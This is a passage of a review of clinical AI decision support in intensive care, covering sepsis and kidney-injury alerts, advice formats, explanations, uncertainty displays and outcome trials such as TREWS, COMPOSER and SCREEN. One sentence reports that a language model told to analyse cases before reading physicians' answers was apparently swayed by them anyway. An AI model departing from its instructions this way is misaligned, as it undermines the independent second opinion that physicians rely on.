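The largest group negotiated, accepting some parts of the advice and changing or postponing others. One doctor accepted a small dose of vasopressor in principle but would have given fluid first and waited a couple of hours for a response. Another was glad to let the software set the exact amount of fluid once they agreed that the patient needed some. The three clinicians in the "consider" group either followed all of the advice, usually when unsure, or rejected all of it.

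The clinicians' choices fully matched the advice in about 42% of decisions (about 30 of 72) when they had seen it, compared with 33% when they had not. Clinicians switched fully to the advice in only 12 decisions. In many of the other matches, the clinician probably already agreed with it.

Advice could also affect clinicians who did not follow it. One doctor in the "ignore" group gave fluid as planned but thought harder about vasopressors than usual. Full agreement with the choice most senior doctors had made unaided fell from 63% to 50% when clinicians received advice, although the difference was not statistically significant. Few clinicians who departed from that choice ended up with the model's plan.

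Eleven clinicians wanted bedside information that the model did not have, such as an ultrasound or the effect of raising the patient's legs, which shows whether the circulation responds to more fluid. Eight expected the advice to follow sepsis guidelines, which recommend fluid before vasopressors. Some found the model's doses absurd, such as 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to sprinkling water on the patient. Such small doses came from how the developers had grouped past treatments, so clinicians were sensible to reject them.

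The study cannot show how much of the other rejected advice was correct, because nobody knew the best treatment for these patients or had tested the model prospectively.

### What the remedies cost

A higher threshold produces fewer alerts but misses more patients. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model for a children's ICU that predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest and unplanned intubation. A threshold chosen for 80% sensitivity gave fewer alerts and a higher positive predictive value than thresholds chosen for 90% or 95%, with a similar median warning time. But it would miss 20 of every 100 events, compared with 5 at 95% sensitivity.

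A hospital can also wait for several high scores before alerting anyone. Gupta and colleagues' SepsisAI issues a warning whenever its score passes a threshold, but raises an alert only after three warnings within five hours. Requiring three warnings increased specificity from 80.1% to 96.8% and lowered sensitivity from 93.1% to 88.2%. Among 1,000 ICU patients, 72 of them with sepsis, the rule would spare staff about 155 false alarms and miss three or four more cases. It would also shorten the median advance notice from six hours to four.

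Gupta and colleagues report that only about 3% of SepsisAI's alerts were false, but half of the patients in that test had sepsis. In a second test, where about 7% of patients had sepsis, 30% of the alerts were false, which is still low for a sepsis model. Both tests used past records.

Silencing repeat alerts would have removed most of the useless work in the invented shift. But an early false alert can then suppress a later true one, as Tuttle and colleagues found with the Epic model. In the AKI trial, clinicians who agreed or disagreed with an alert did not see it again for 48 hours. Those who had not responded could still see it, but a doctor who rejected an alert on Monday would see no other until Wednesday, even if the patient's creatinine doubled in between. Resuming alerts early when the score or a key result changes substantially would reduce this risk but produce more alerts.

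Silencing can also fail because of how staff use the software. In the children's ICU mentioned above, nurses had to complete a second form correctly to stop the alert, and further alerts followed when they did not.

Sending alerts to nurses saves doctors time. Boussina and colleagues chose nurses because they open charts often. An emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and would see an alert only after opening the right chart. But relaying alerts through nurses adds a step at which a true alert can be missed. If nurses pass on 90% of true alerts and doctors act on 90% of those, doctors will not act on 19 of every 100 true alerts.

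Shashikumar and colleagues suggest that a central team could review alerts as a second check alongside normal care. The team might have more time to check each alert. But its members could not examine the patient, so unless they called someone on the unit, they would lack the bedside information that many clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study wanted.

The last option is for the model to withhold a risk score when a patient's data are too unlike the examples used to develop it. COMPOSER labels these cases "indeterminate". In ICU patients at a hospital not involved in its development, it raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. For a 20-bed unit, that is about 10 false alarms in a 12-hour shift instead of 71. However, the PPV barely differed (24.3% and 23.0%), which is hard to reconcile with such a large reduction in false alarms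 unless the two measures count alarms differently.

COMPOSER seems to miss few sepsis cases by abstaining. Across the patient groups, a median of 1.1% of patients with sepsis had an indeterminate result throughout the period when the model should have warned staff. In intensive care, it abstained in 12 to 14% of the time windows before sepsis, so warnings for some other patients may have come later. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious what staff should do with an indeterminate result. They suggest giving the reason for it, so that a doctor could, for example, order more blood tests when too much data is missing.

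## How the form of advice changes the decision

Software can use the same set of predictions to show an intensivist one recommended treatment, a few treatments to consider or a few to avoid. Sivaraman and colleagues compared these formats in their October 2026 preprint. They focused on complicated sepsis cases because guidelines already settle much of the treatment in simpler ones, leaving little room for advice to help.

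### Learning from similar patients

The advice came from a model that ranks treatments for the next four hours. The team trained it to reconstruct the records of 21,065 ICU patients with probable sepsis from corrupted versions. To do this, the model has to represent each patient's condition as a set of numbers, which are similar for patients in similar conditions. For a new patient, it finds the 100 most similar cases and groups them by the treatment they received.

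The model distinguishes 12 treatments. Each combines one of four choices about fluid (none, up to 1 litre, more than 1 litre, or a diuretic to remove it) with one of three about vasopressors (none, one or several). A treatment's predicted risk is the share of similar patients who died in hospital after receiving it, and the model recommends the treatment with the lowest risk. The invented numbers below illustrate the calculation for the woman with the falling blood pressure.

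| Treatment | Similar patients | Died in hospital | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 litre, one vasopressor | 25 | 8 | 32% |
| Up to 1 litre, one vasopressor | 45 | 12 | 27% |
| No fluid, one vasopressor | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| No fluid, no vasopressor | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The model would recommend giving her neither fluid nor a vasopressor. But doctors may have left those ten patients untreated because they were visibly recovering, in which case their survival is poor evidence of what would happen to her. With so few patients, one more death would also have doubled the predicted risk. An example screen in the preprint shows similar advice from the model, to stop fluids and wean the patient off all vasopressors.

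Sivaraman and colleagues first tested the recommendations on the records of 6,928 other patients. They gave more weight to patients whose doctors had chosen what the model would have recommended. Survival scored 15 points and death −15, with small adjustments for changes in the SOFA score. The model's treatments scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' own (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61).

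If the whole difference came from deaths, it would mean about 10 fewer deaths per 100 patients, which seems too large an effect to expect from adjusting fluid and vasopressors. The estimate also depends heavily on the few patients for whom the model and the doctors agreed over many periods in a row, although the team capped the largest weights. The model and the doctors agreed about fluid 67.6% of the time and about vasopressors 90.5% of the time. If agreement were independent across treatments and periods, they would agree on both treatments in about 61% of four-hour periods, but in ten periods in a row less than 1% of the time.

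The model's advantage disappeared in most kinds of complicated case.

| Patients | Share of the total | Model's value minus doctors' (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) |
| Abnormal values in at least five of eight groups of measurements | 21% | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) |
| At least four plausible treatments | 16% | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) |
| Plausible treatments that differ widely | 40% | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) |
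| SOFA score of 10 or more | 26% | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) |

The model's performance relative to the doctors was significantly worse for patients with many abnormal values, and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely, than for other patients. The intervals for the complicated groups all include zero, so these results do not show that the model was worse than the doctors there. Severity alone had no such effect (last row). A very sick patient with one obvious problem may be easier to advise on than a less sick patient whose heart failure and low blood pressure call for opposite treatments.

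### One plan, several plans or a warning

Between October and December 2025, 228 American critical care physicians chose treatments for up to six complicated written cases drawn from real patients. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider (those with the lowest predicted risk), or one to three options to avoid (those with the highest). Each physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice.

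Five experienced intensivists, who had not seen the model's output, had already rated 14 to 16 possible plans for each case from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
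| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice. The only significant difference was between giving a single recommendation and listing options to avoid. The odds ratio favoured the single recommendation over no advice (1.69, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.58), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077).

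The team had preregistered an analysis of the full 7-point ratings but later switched to the share of optimal choices, which is easier to interpret. In the planned analysis, the single recommendation's advantage over no advice was smaller (odds ratio 1.22, 0.89 to 1.67), and its advantage over advice on which options to avoid was only just significant (p = 0.049). In a further analysis that adjusted for the quality of the advice and counted any "good enough" plan as a success, the single recommendation did better than no advice. A benefit is possible, but the experiment does not establish one.

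The last column of the table shows simulated results. A single plan is either optimal for a case or not, so 31.8% implies that the model recommended an optimal plan in about two of the six cases. Physicians who saw its recommendations still made an optimal choice more than half the time.

In this experiment, less prescriptive advice did not protect doctors from the model's mistakes, although earlier research had suggested it would by making them think for themselves. Physicians who saw options to consider chose one of the listed plans in 38.5% of cases, compared with 15.6% without advice. When the listed plans were poor, the share still rose, from 1.8% without advice to 17.8% with it. One physician found it frustrating to receive opposing recommendations with similar confidence.

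Advice that listed plans to avoid had little effect, because physicians seldom chose those plans anyway. But when the advice wrongly warned against a good plan, the share of physicians who chose a plan on the list fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. In their comments, 23 physicians wrote that they would rather hear what to do than what not to do.

### Moving next to the advice

To find out how physicians had done better than their advice, Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the plans on a grid, with fluid along one side and vasopressors along the other. They called a plan "adjacent" if it matched the recommendation for one treatment and differed by one step for the other. For example, if the software recommends up to 1 litre of fluid and no vasopressor, the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor is an adjacent plan. More than 1 litre with one vasopressor is not, because it differs for both treatments.

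| Physician's choice | Without advice | With one recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended plan | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| An adjacent plan, all cases | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| An adjacent plan, good advice | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| An adjacent plan, poor advice | 25.5% | 38.8% |

Physicians who received good advice chose plans adjacent to the recommended one less often, in many cases probably because they chose the recommended plan instead. More physicians chose an adjacent plan when the advice was poor, although this increase was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.09). With poor advice, adjacent plans were also much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

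One case was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53. She had already received a litre of fluid, and her doctor could hear faint crackles in her lungs. Physicians who saw a recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a plan that made the vasopressor conditional on how she responded. The model could not have recommended such a plan, because none of its 12 treatments is conditional.

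Sivaraman and colleagues call this behaviour advice adaptation. In their view, when a recommendation conflicts with a physician's plan, the physician reassesses the patient and then moves towards the advice without fully accepting it. Physicians tended to accept the fluid part of the recommendation and change the vasopressor part. Some comments support this account, but only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments wrote that the advice had made them think harder about a case. Five of those seven had seen a single recommendation.

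Part of this pattern could have a simpler explanation, which is that some physicians move towards any recommendation without judging its quality. Suppose a third of physicians move one step towards the recommended plan. With good advice, 20% might start on that plan, 50% one step away and 30% two steps away. After the advice, the share one step away falls from 50% to 43%. With poor advice, 2% might start on the recommended plan, 25% one step away and 73% two steps away, and the share one step away rises from 25% to 41%. These physicians would appear to treat good and poor advice differently, although they follow the same rule in both cases. The actual drop with good advice was much steeper, so this habit is probably not the full explanation. However, physicians did not adopt the recommended plan significantly more often when it was good than when it was poor, which suggests that they had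 trouble telling the difference.

Adaptation helped because the best plans were often close to the model's poor ones. If the best plan had been on the other side of the grid, moving towards the advice would have taken clinicians further away from it. Six cases are too few to show how often a model's mistakes are close to the best plan. The team also added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain the main result.

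The ratings are also uncertain. The five experts' scores differed by more than three points for 28 of the 88 plans, and they settled these by discussion. In some cases the top-rated plan scored only 5, so an "optimal" plan might be only somewhat likely to help. The participating physicians were mostly lung specialists at academic hospitals who were willing to join a study of AI, and no real patient received any of the treatments. The experiment also cannot show how the formats would affect decisions in simpler cases, where the model is more often right and adapting its advice might make it worse.

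### Information without a recommendation

An interface can influence a doctor without recommending anything. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, treat each piece of information on the screen as a separate "reasoning cue" and examine how it affects a doctor's thinking. They joined six ICU teams on their rounds, then asked 25 fellows (doctors training in a specialty) to think aloud about four complicated sepsis cases. Each fellow used a different interface for each of three cases and none for the fourth. The same kind of nearest-neighbour model supplied eight cues.

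| Cue | What it typically led fellows to do |
|---|---|
| Features that make the patient unusual | Look for an explanation of conflicting findings |
| Features that the patient shares with similar patients | Nothing that the researchers observed |
| Risk score | Try a small treatment and watch the response, if the risk was moderate |
| Difference in risk between plans | Choose between plans they already had in mind |
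| How often other doctors chose a plan | Doubt a plan that few others had chosen |
| Whether most doctors agreed on one plan | Feel more confident, or reconsider |
| Mention of a plan | Consider a plan they might have overlooked |
| Recommended plan | Accept, reject or adapt it |

Merely mentioning a treatment could have a large effect. One man in his seventies had worsening lungs, possibly from too much fluid. Of the 19 fellows whose screen mentioned diuretics, 12 considered giving them, and 9 of those did. Only 1 of the 6 fellows without AI considered them.

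For another patient, the software flagged a history of heart valve disease, although a recent scan had shown no significant problem. Four of the five fellows who saw this flag looked for more evidence about her heart and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six fellows without AI gave her more than a litre. The flag led to a bolder decision than the software would have suggested. It is unknown whether the decision was better, because the study did not measure decision quality and only five or six fellows used each interface for each case.

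Fellows wanted different cues at different times. Some preferred to form their own impression of a patient before seeing the patient's unusual features, and expected that information to be most useful when treatment was not working. The clinicians in this study saw little use for AI in starting antibiotics, which hospital protocols largely dictate. They were more interested in help with decisions that vary between doctors, such as how much fluid to give.

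### What an explanation adds

An older experiment separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 ICU doctors to use a computer to prescribe hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline for patients with sepsis. Depending on the case, the doctors saw only the patient's data, the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the doses the AI Clinician recommended, or those recommendations with an explanation.

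| Information added | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms/kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The software's recommendation changed prescriptions significantly, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. Showing doctors their colleagues' doses had no significant effect. The two sources suggested different doses and presented them differently, so this does not prove that doctors trust software more than colleagues. The experiment also had no correct doses to compare prescriptions against, so a larger change was not necessarily an improvement.

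The explanation's form may be part of why it had no effect. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a dose for each. The explanation listed the five features in which the patient was most typical of the group. Doctors could therefore see why the software had put the patient in that group, but not why the dose was right. The fellows in the think-aloud study also seemed to ignore features that a patient shared with others, but they stopped to think about unusual ones.

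Doctors' opinions also poorly predicted their behaviour in this experiment. How useful they found the explanations did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice, and enthusiasm for AI made no significant difference either. Nagendran and colleagues suggest other reasons for the result. The recommendation alone may already have persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion, or doctors may have formed a habit early in the 16 cases of using or skipping the explanations. The recommended doses also came without a range or any measure of confidence, which might have affected how doctors used them.

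### Showing uncertainty

A sepsis score of 50% can come from a complete set of results, some suggesting sepsis and others not, or from a record with so many gaps that the next result might move the score to 20% or 80%. A range around the score would let a doctor tell these situations apart.

There is little evidence that telling clinicians how certain the software is improves their decisions, and most of it comes from outside intensive care. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two studies that tested this. In one, clinicians' diagnoses improved overall but got worse when the software was highly certain. In the other, explanations of uncertain recommendations helped experts but not non-experts.

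In a small randomised trial, pharmacists did better when AI advice included an estimate of its certainty. According to *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, each pharmacist completed 100 mock checks of dispensed medicines with AI help and 100 without, and half of the pharmacists saw the estimate. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* reports that this half generally decided faster and were partly protected against bad advice to approve the wrong medicine. Without the estimate, AI help slowed pharmacists down, and bad advice made them less accurate. Only 15 pharmacists in each group completed the trial, and every check had a right answer, whereas there is often no single right choice between fluid and a vasopressor.

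Displayed certainty is useful only if it is accurate. If software is right in only 70% of the cases where it displays 95% certainty, the display will discourage doctors from checking advice that is wrong 30% of the time.

### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

Another way to limit a score's influence is to hide it until the doctor has made an estimate. The doctor can then compare the score with that estimate, but the score can still influence the final decision. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology, participants gave the software's prediction nearly as much weight as their own independent estimates when making their final ones. They did this whether or not the software was accurate, and time pressure made the effect stronger. The radiologists who moved only about 18% towards an AI's predictions were influenced much less, so the effect seems to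 depend heavily on the task.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the timing of AI advice affects physicians' diagnoses. Seventy American physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4, a language model. Some consulted it from the start, while others gave their own answers first and revised them after consulting it.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
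| Physicians' own first answers | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before consulting the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who consulted the AI first | 85% |

The difference between the last two groups was not significant. However, physicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The model alone scored close to 90%, so physicians who saw its answers early were mostly seeing good advice. The trial does not show which order is safer when the advice is wrong. Deference to the AI matters most in those cases, and in the Columbia experiment on skin conditions, physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer first.

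Everett and colleagues instructed the language model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced its analysis. A sepsis score that uses a doctor's orders is similarly influenced by her judgement. To get an independent second opinion, a doctor who has just ordered cultures would need the score calculated before the order, and would need to record her own estimate before seeing it.

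### Suggesting the next test

Software can also help before the doctor decides, by suggesting which missing result would be most informative. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes SepsisLab, a prototype that does this for sepsis. It shows the current risk, a forecast for the next four hours with a range around it, and the five laboratory tests that would narrow the range most.

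To calculate the range, SepsisLab fills in the missing results many times with plausible values and runs its model on each version of the record. The spread of the resulting risks is the uncertainty, U. For each missing test i, the software then tries 500 possible results and averages the uncertainty that would remain after each one:

expected reduction = U − (U₁ + U₂ + … + U₅₀₀)/500.

Suppose the woman's lactate and white cell count are both missing, and her estimated risk has a spread of 12 percentage points. If a lactate result would reduce the spread to 5 points on average and a white cell count would reduce it to 9, the software ranks lactate first. The doctor can click on a test to see how its result might change the forecast before sending blood to the lab.

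On past ICU records, the model had an AUROC of 0.79 with no laboratory results and 0.90 with all of them. With only 9.6% of the results, chosen by the software, it reached 0.89. This suggests that most laboratory results add little to the prediction once the model has the most informative ones. But the software could choose only among tests that doctors had already ordered, so the comparison does not show how well the software would do for patients whose doctors had not ordered the right test.

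The developers showed the prototype to six clinicians, who had earlier complained that their hospital's sepsis alert came too late and did not help them decide what to do next. All six liked the test suggestions, and one said that a prompt to repeat a lactate would be helpful. One also warned against showing too much information at once. The sessions lasted about half an hour, and the developers did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

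The test that most reduces the model's uncertainty may not be the one that helps the doctor most. In the small points model described earlier, the woman's risk was 43% without a lactate result and would rise to 55% if the lactate was high. A doctor who gives antibiotics once the risk reaches 20% would give them in either case. An ultrasound of her heart could change her treatment far more, but SepsisLab would not suggest one, because it ranks only laboratory tests that its model uses.

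## What happened to patients when scores went live

The clinicians who tried SepsisLab liked its suggestions, but a hospital can find out whether such software helps patients only by using it in their care and measuring the outcomes. For *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) looked for randomised trials of such software in adult ICUs up to November 2025. They found ten, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI and five tested other computerised decision support.

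In eight of the ten trials, there was improvement in at least one process measure, such as how early staff recognised deterioration or how closely they followed a protocol. Mortality was lower in two trials. Process measures record what staff did, which does not always help the patient. For example, giving antibiotics within an hour would count as an improvement in sepsis care even if the patient's blood pressure was falling because of a heart attack, which antibiotics do not treat.

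Munoz and colleagues also found that trial reports often left out which version of the algorithm was running and how clinicians interacted with it. So when a trial shows no benefit, it can be hard to tell whether the score was poor or staff ignored a good one.

### The two trials with fewer deaths

According to Munoz and colleagues, one of the two positive trials tested a sepsis prediction model. This is probably the trial by Shimabukuro and colleagues that Boussina and colleagues mention. In that trial of only 142 patients on wards and in ICUs, mortality was lower and stays were shorter when staff used a machine-learning algorithm for severe sepsis.

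In a trial that small, only a very large difference can reach statistical significance. With 71 patients in each group and a death rate of about 15%, mortality would have to differ between the groups by about 12 percentage points, or about nine deaths. If the algorithm's real benefit were 3 points, it would reach significance only if chance made it look four times as large. A significant result from such a trial therefore probably exaggerates the benefit, even if there is one.

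The other positive trial tested a machine-learning early-warning system. It is probably the one that NEJM Journal Watch summarises, in which an algorithm predicted deterioration from nurses' real-time documentation. Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or go without it. Mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients.

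This is much stronger evidence, although staff knew which units had the system, and dividing 74 units at random is more likely to produce unequal groups than dividing 60,000 patients. But fewer than 1% of these patients died, compared with 8.5% who died in the ICU in the Ghent study described earlier, so most of them cannot have been critically ill. If Munoz and colleagues did count this trial, more than half of their 100,000 patients came from it, and there is less evidence from intensive care than that total suggests.

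The algorithm used nurses' documentation, so its score may partly reflect a nurse's worry. Such a score gives the nurse little new information, but it may alert a doctor who has not seen the patient to that worry.

### TREWS and the promptly answered alerts

The most widely cited result for a sepsis alert comes from TREWS. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that American regulators have since cleared the system for sale. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a community hospital that used TREWS in the emergency department, on the wards and in the ICU.

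*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives figures from a study at five hospitals, in which 6,877 patients met criteria for sepsis. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. The absolute and relative reductions imply a mortality of about 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without it.

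The study compared patients whose alerts got different responses. Nobody assigned the responses at random, so the patients may have differed in other ways too. To illustrate how much this could matter, consider an invented group of 1,000 patients in which prompt confirmation makes no difference to anyone's survival. Half have sepsis that is easy to recognise, with fever and an obvious source, and 12% of them die. The other half have a confusing illness, perhaps with heart failure as well, and 20% of them die.

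| | Confirmed within three hours | Deaths | Confirmed later or never | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to recognise | 350 | 42 (12%) | 150 | 18 (12%) |
| Hard to recognise | 150 | 30 (20%) | 350 | 70 (20%) |
| All | 500 | 72 (14.4%) | 500 | 88 (17.6%) |

Mortality is 3.2 points lower with prompt confirmation only because clinicians more often confirmed alerts for patients who were likely to survive. This difference is almost the same as in the TREWS study. Statistical adjustment can remove such a difference if the record shows which patients were hard to diagnose. The TREWS study adjusted its figures, but charts don't record how confusing a patient looked at the bedside. Staffing may also matter, because a unit with enough nurses to answer alerts quickly can also provide other care quickly.

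The bias could also make prompt answers look less useful than they are, because a doctor may treat the sickest patients first and answer their alerts afterwards.

Even if prompt confirmation did benefit patients, that would not show that the alert caused the benefit. Some of the doctors who confirmed an alert quickly must already have suspected sepsis and would have treated it without the alert. To measure the alert's effect, researchers would have to compare all patients who could have had an alert, however staff responded, with similar patients who could not.

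Later accounts often omit these qualifications. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* says that mortality "was reduced" when clinicians acted within three hours, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* credits TREWS with getting antibiotics to patients 1.85 hours sooner. If that figure also compares prompt responses with late ones, it has the same weakness, since a doctor who quickly confirms sepsis will usually prescribe quickly too.

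### COMPOSER before and after

Boussina and colleagues avoided this problem by including every patient with sepsis, whether or not anyone answered an alert. At two San Diego emergency departments, they studied 5,065 patients from the 705 days before COMPOSER's alerts began and 1,152 from the 145 days afterwards. They report that the alerts were associated with a fall in hospital mortality of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 more survivors among the 1,152.

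Observed mortality fell by less, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The 1.9-point estimate compares that 9.5% with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted for those months without COMPOSER. More than half of the estimated benefit is a predicted rise that did not happen. The observed fall of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance, since a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 1.1.

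A rise may have been a reasonable prediction, since the alerts ran from December to April and the model adjusted for the season, earlier trends and how ill the patients were. But the data began in January 2021, so the model's estimate of winter's effect on mortality was based mainly on pandemic winters. If those winters were unusually deadly, the predicted 11.4% is too high.

The number of patients with sepsis also rose, from 7.2 a day to 7.9, while deaths among them stayed at about 0.75 a day. Perhaps the departments were busier and treated patients better. Or the alerts may have led staff to test and treat milder infections, which would then have counted as sepsis and lowered the death rate without saving anyone. The patients' median SOFA score and lactate were the same in both periods, which is evidence against the second explanation, although adding a tenth more patients, all with mild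 cases, would hardly change a median.

Some benefit is possible, but 22 lives saved looks like a high estimate because the changes in treatment seem small. The share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 82.8% to 84.6%, which is about 21 extra patients if the measure applied to all 1,152. This change alone could explain the estimate only if nearly all of them would otherwise have died. Patients who would have received antibiotics on time anyway may also have got them sooner, and the share of patients with shock or low blood pressure who received the recommended fluid rose from 54.2% to 59.3%.

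Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The team ran no other sepsis initiatives at the time, but a new alert can make staff think more about sepsis for a few months, whatever its accuracy. The team also did not study patients who had an alert but no sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial of a sepsis alert in an emergency department in Thailand, in which 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. The review found only three studies of emergency department alerts that measured what happened in practice as well as accuracy, and two of these reported significant benefits for patients. Those two are evidently the studies of TREWS and COMPOSER,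 so the Thai trial, the only randomised study of the three, showed faster treatment but no clear benefit for patients.

### A staggered start on the wards

The largest randomised trial of sepsis alerts, SCREEN, took place on ordinary wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*). Its alert fired when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low systolic blood pressure or an altered mental state. It used no machine learning. A rule like this would fire almost constantly on sedated patients in intensive care.

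All the wards started with alerts that nobody could see. Every two or three months another group of wards, in random order, switched to visible alerts, until all of them had switched. This stepped-wedge design lets a hospital introduce software everywhere and still have a comparison group, but the patients with visible alerts mostly come from later months than the patients without them.

The COVID-19 pandemic began during SCREEN. Critical Care Reviews reports that 11.8% of patients on wards with visible alerts had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of patients on wards without them. Mortality was 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without, but after adjustment for the time period and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

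Both results can be true if more of the patients with alerts came from a period when mortality was higher. Suppose mortality without alerts is 2.6% early in the trial and 4.2% later, and alerts reduce it by 15% in both periods, to 2.2% and 3.6%. If two thirds of the patients without alerts come from the early period and two thirds of those with alerts come from the later one, overall mortality is 3.1% in both groups.

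As with COMPOSER, the benefit depends on an estimate of how much mortality would otherwise have risen. SCREEN has a better basis for its estimate because, for most of the trial, some randomly chosen wards still had silent alerts. The team had also planned the analysis in advance. But the COVID surges affected some wards more than others, and the researchers had to exclude wards while hospitals were using them as ICUs.

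Nurses acknowledged the alerts for 73% of the patients who triggered a visible one. Treatment changed less than this might suggest.

| After an alert | Visible | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate measured within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluid within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Blood cultures during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

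Some results were worse with visible alerts. After adjustment, patients had 24% higher odds of an emergency call for cardiac arrest, 20% higher odds of starting dialysis and 30% higher odds of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics. More antibiotic treatment could explain the bowel infections. The extra dialysis is harder to explain, but some patients may have survived long enough to need it, or the treatments that followed an alert may have harmed their kidneys. Fewer patients needed vasopressors and fewer acquired drug-resistant bacteria, which would not be expected from overtreatment alone.

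### Kidney alerts and deaths at two hospitals

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, avoided the problem of timing by randomising individual patients. This six-hospital trial, mentioned earlier, included 6,030 patients, about a third of them in intensive care. When someone opened the record of a patient whose creatinine already met the criteria for AKI, the software randomly assigned the patient to visible or silent alerts.

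Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with visible alerts and 20.9% of the others had died, started dialysis or progressed to a worse stage of AKI. The relative risk was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13), so a large overall benefit is unlikely. The same clinicians often treated patients from both groups and may have applied what they learned from the alerts to everyone, which would have hidden part of any effect.

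The results differed between hospitals.

| | Patients | Relative risk of death with visible alerts (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 5,265 | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 765 | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients with visible alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of those without them (8.6%). Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, and had added a formal test for differences between them before alerts began at either non-teaching hospital. But they grouped the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, which made a striking difference more likely to turn up. Chance may explain some of the excess deaths, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

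Nobody knows how the alerts could have caused these deaths. Across all six hospitals, 38.4% of patients with visible alerts had an order for intravenous fluid within a day, compared with 34.8% of those without, although the alert did not suggest giving fluid. Fluid helps some patients with AKI and harms others, but the treatment changes the team measured did not appear to account for the deaths. In Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), Wilson also raised the possibility that the alerts distracted clinicians.

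Two ethics boards had let the team enrol patients without asking for consent, partly because they judged that an alert was unlikely to affect patients' welfare. During the trial, the safety board checked combined data from all six hospitals, so excess deaths at two small ones could easily have gone unnoticed until the end. A hospital that switches on the same alert without a trial would be even less likely to notice excess deaths, because it has no comparison group.

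### The score or the response?

Whoever saw any of these alerts decided what to do next. At eleven hospitals in New Jersey, the software instead called a rapid response team, critical care staff who go to patients deteriorating on the wards. Nahass and colleagues published the results in NEJM AI, and RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, announced them in July 2026.

The software was Epic's Deterioration Index, which recalculates a patient's risk every 15 minutes. According to Becker's Hospital Review, during an earlier pilot at its flagship hospital, the organisation set the highest risk level at a score of 60 or more and decided to alert the rapid response team instead of the patient's own nurse or doctor.

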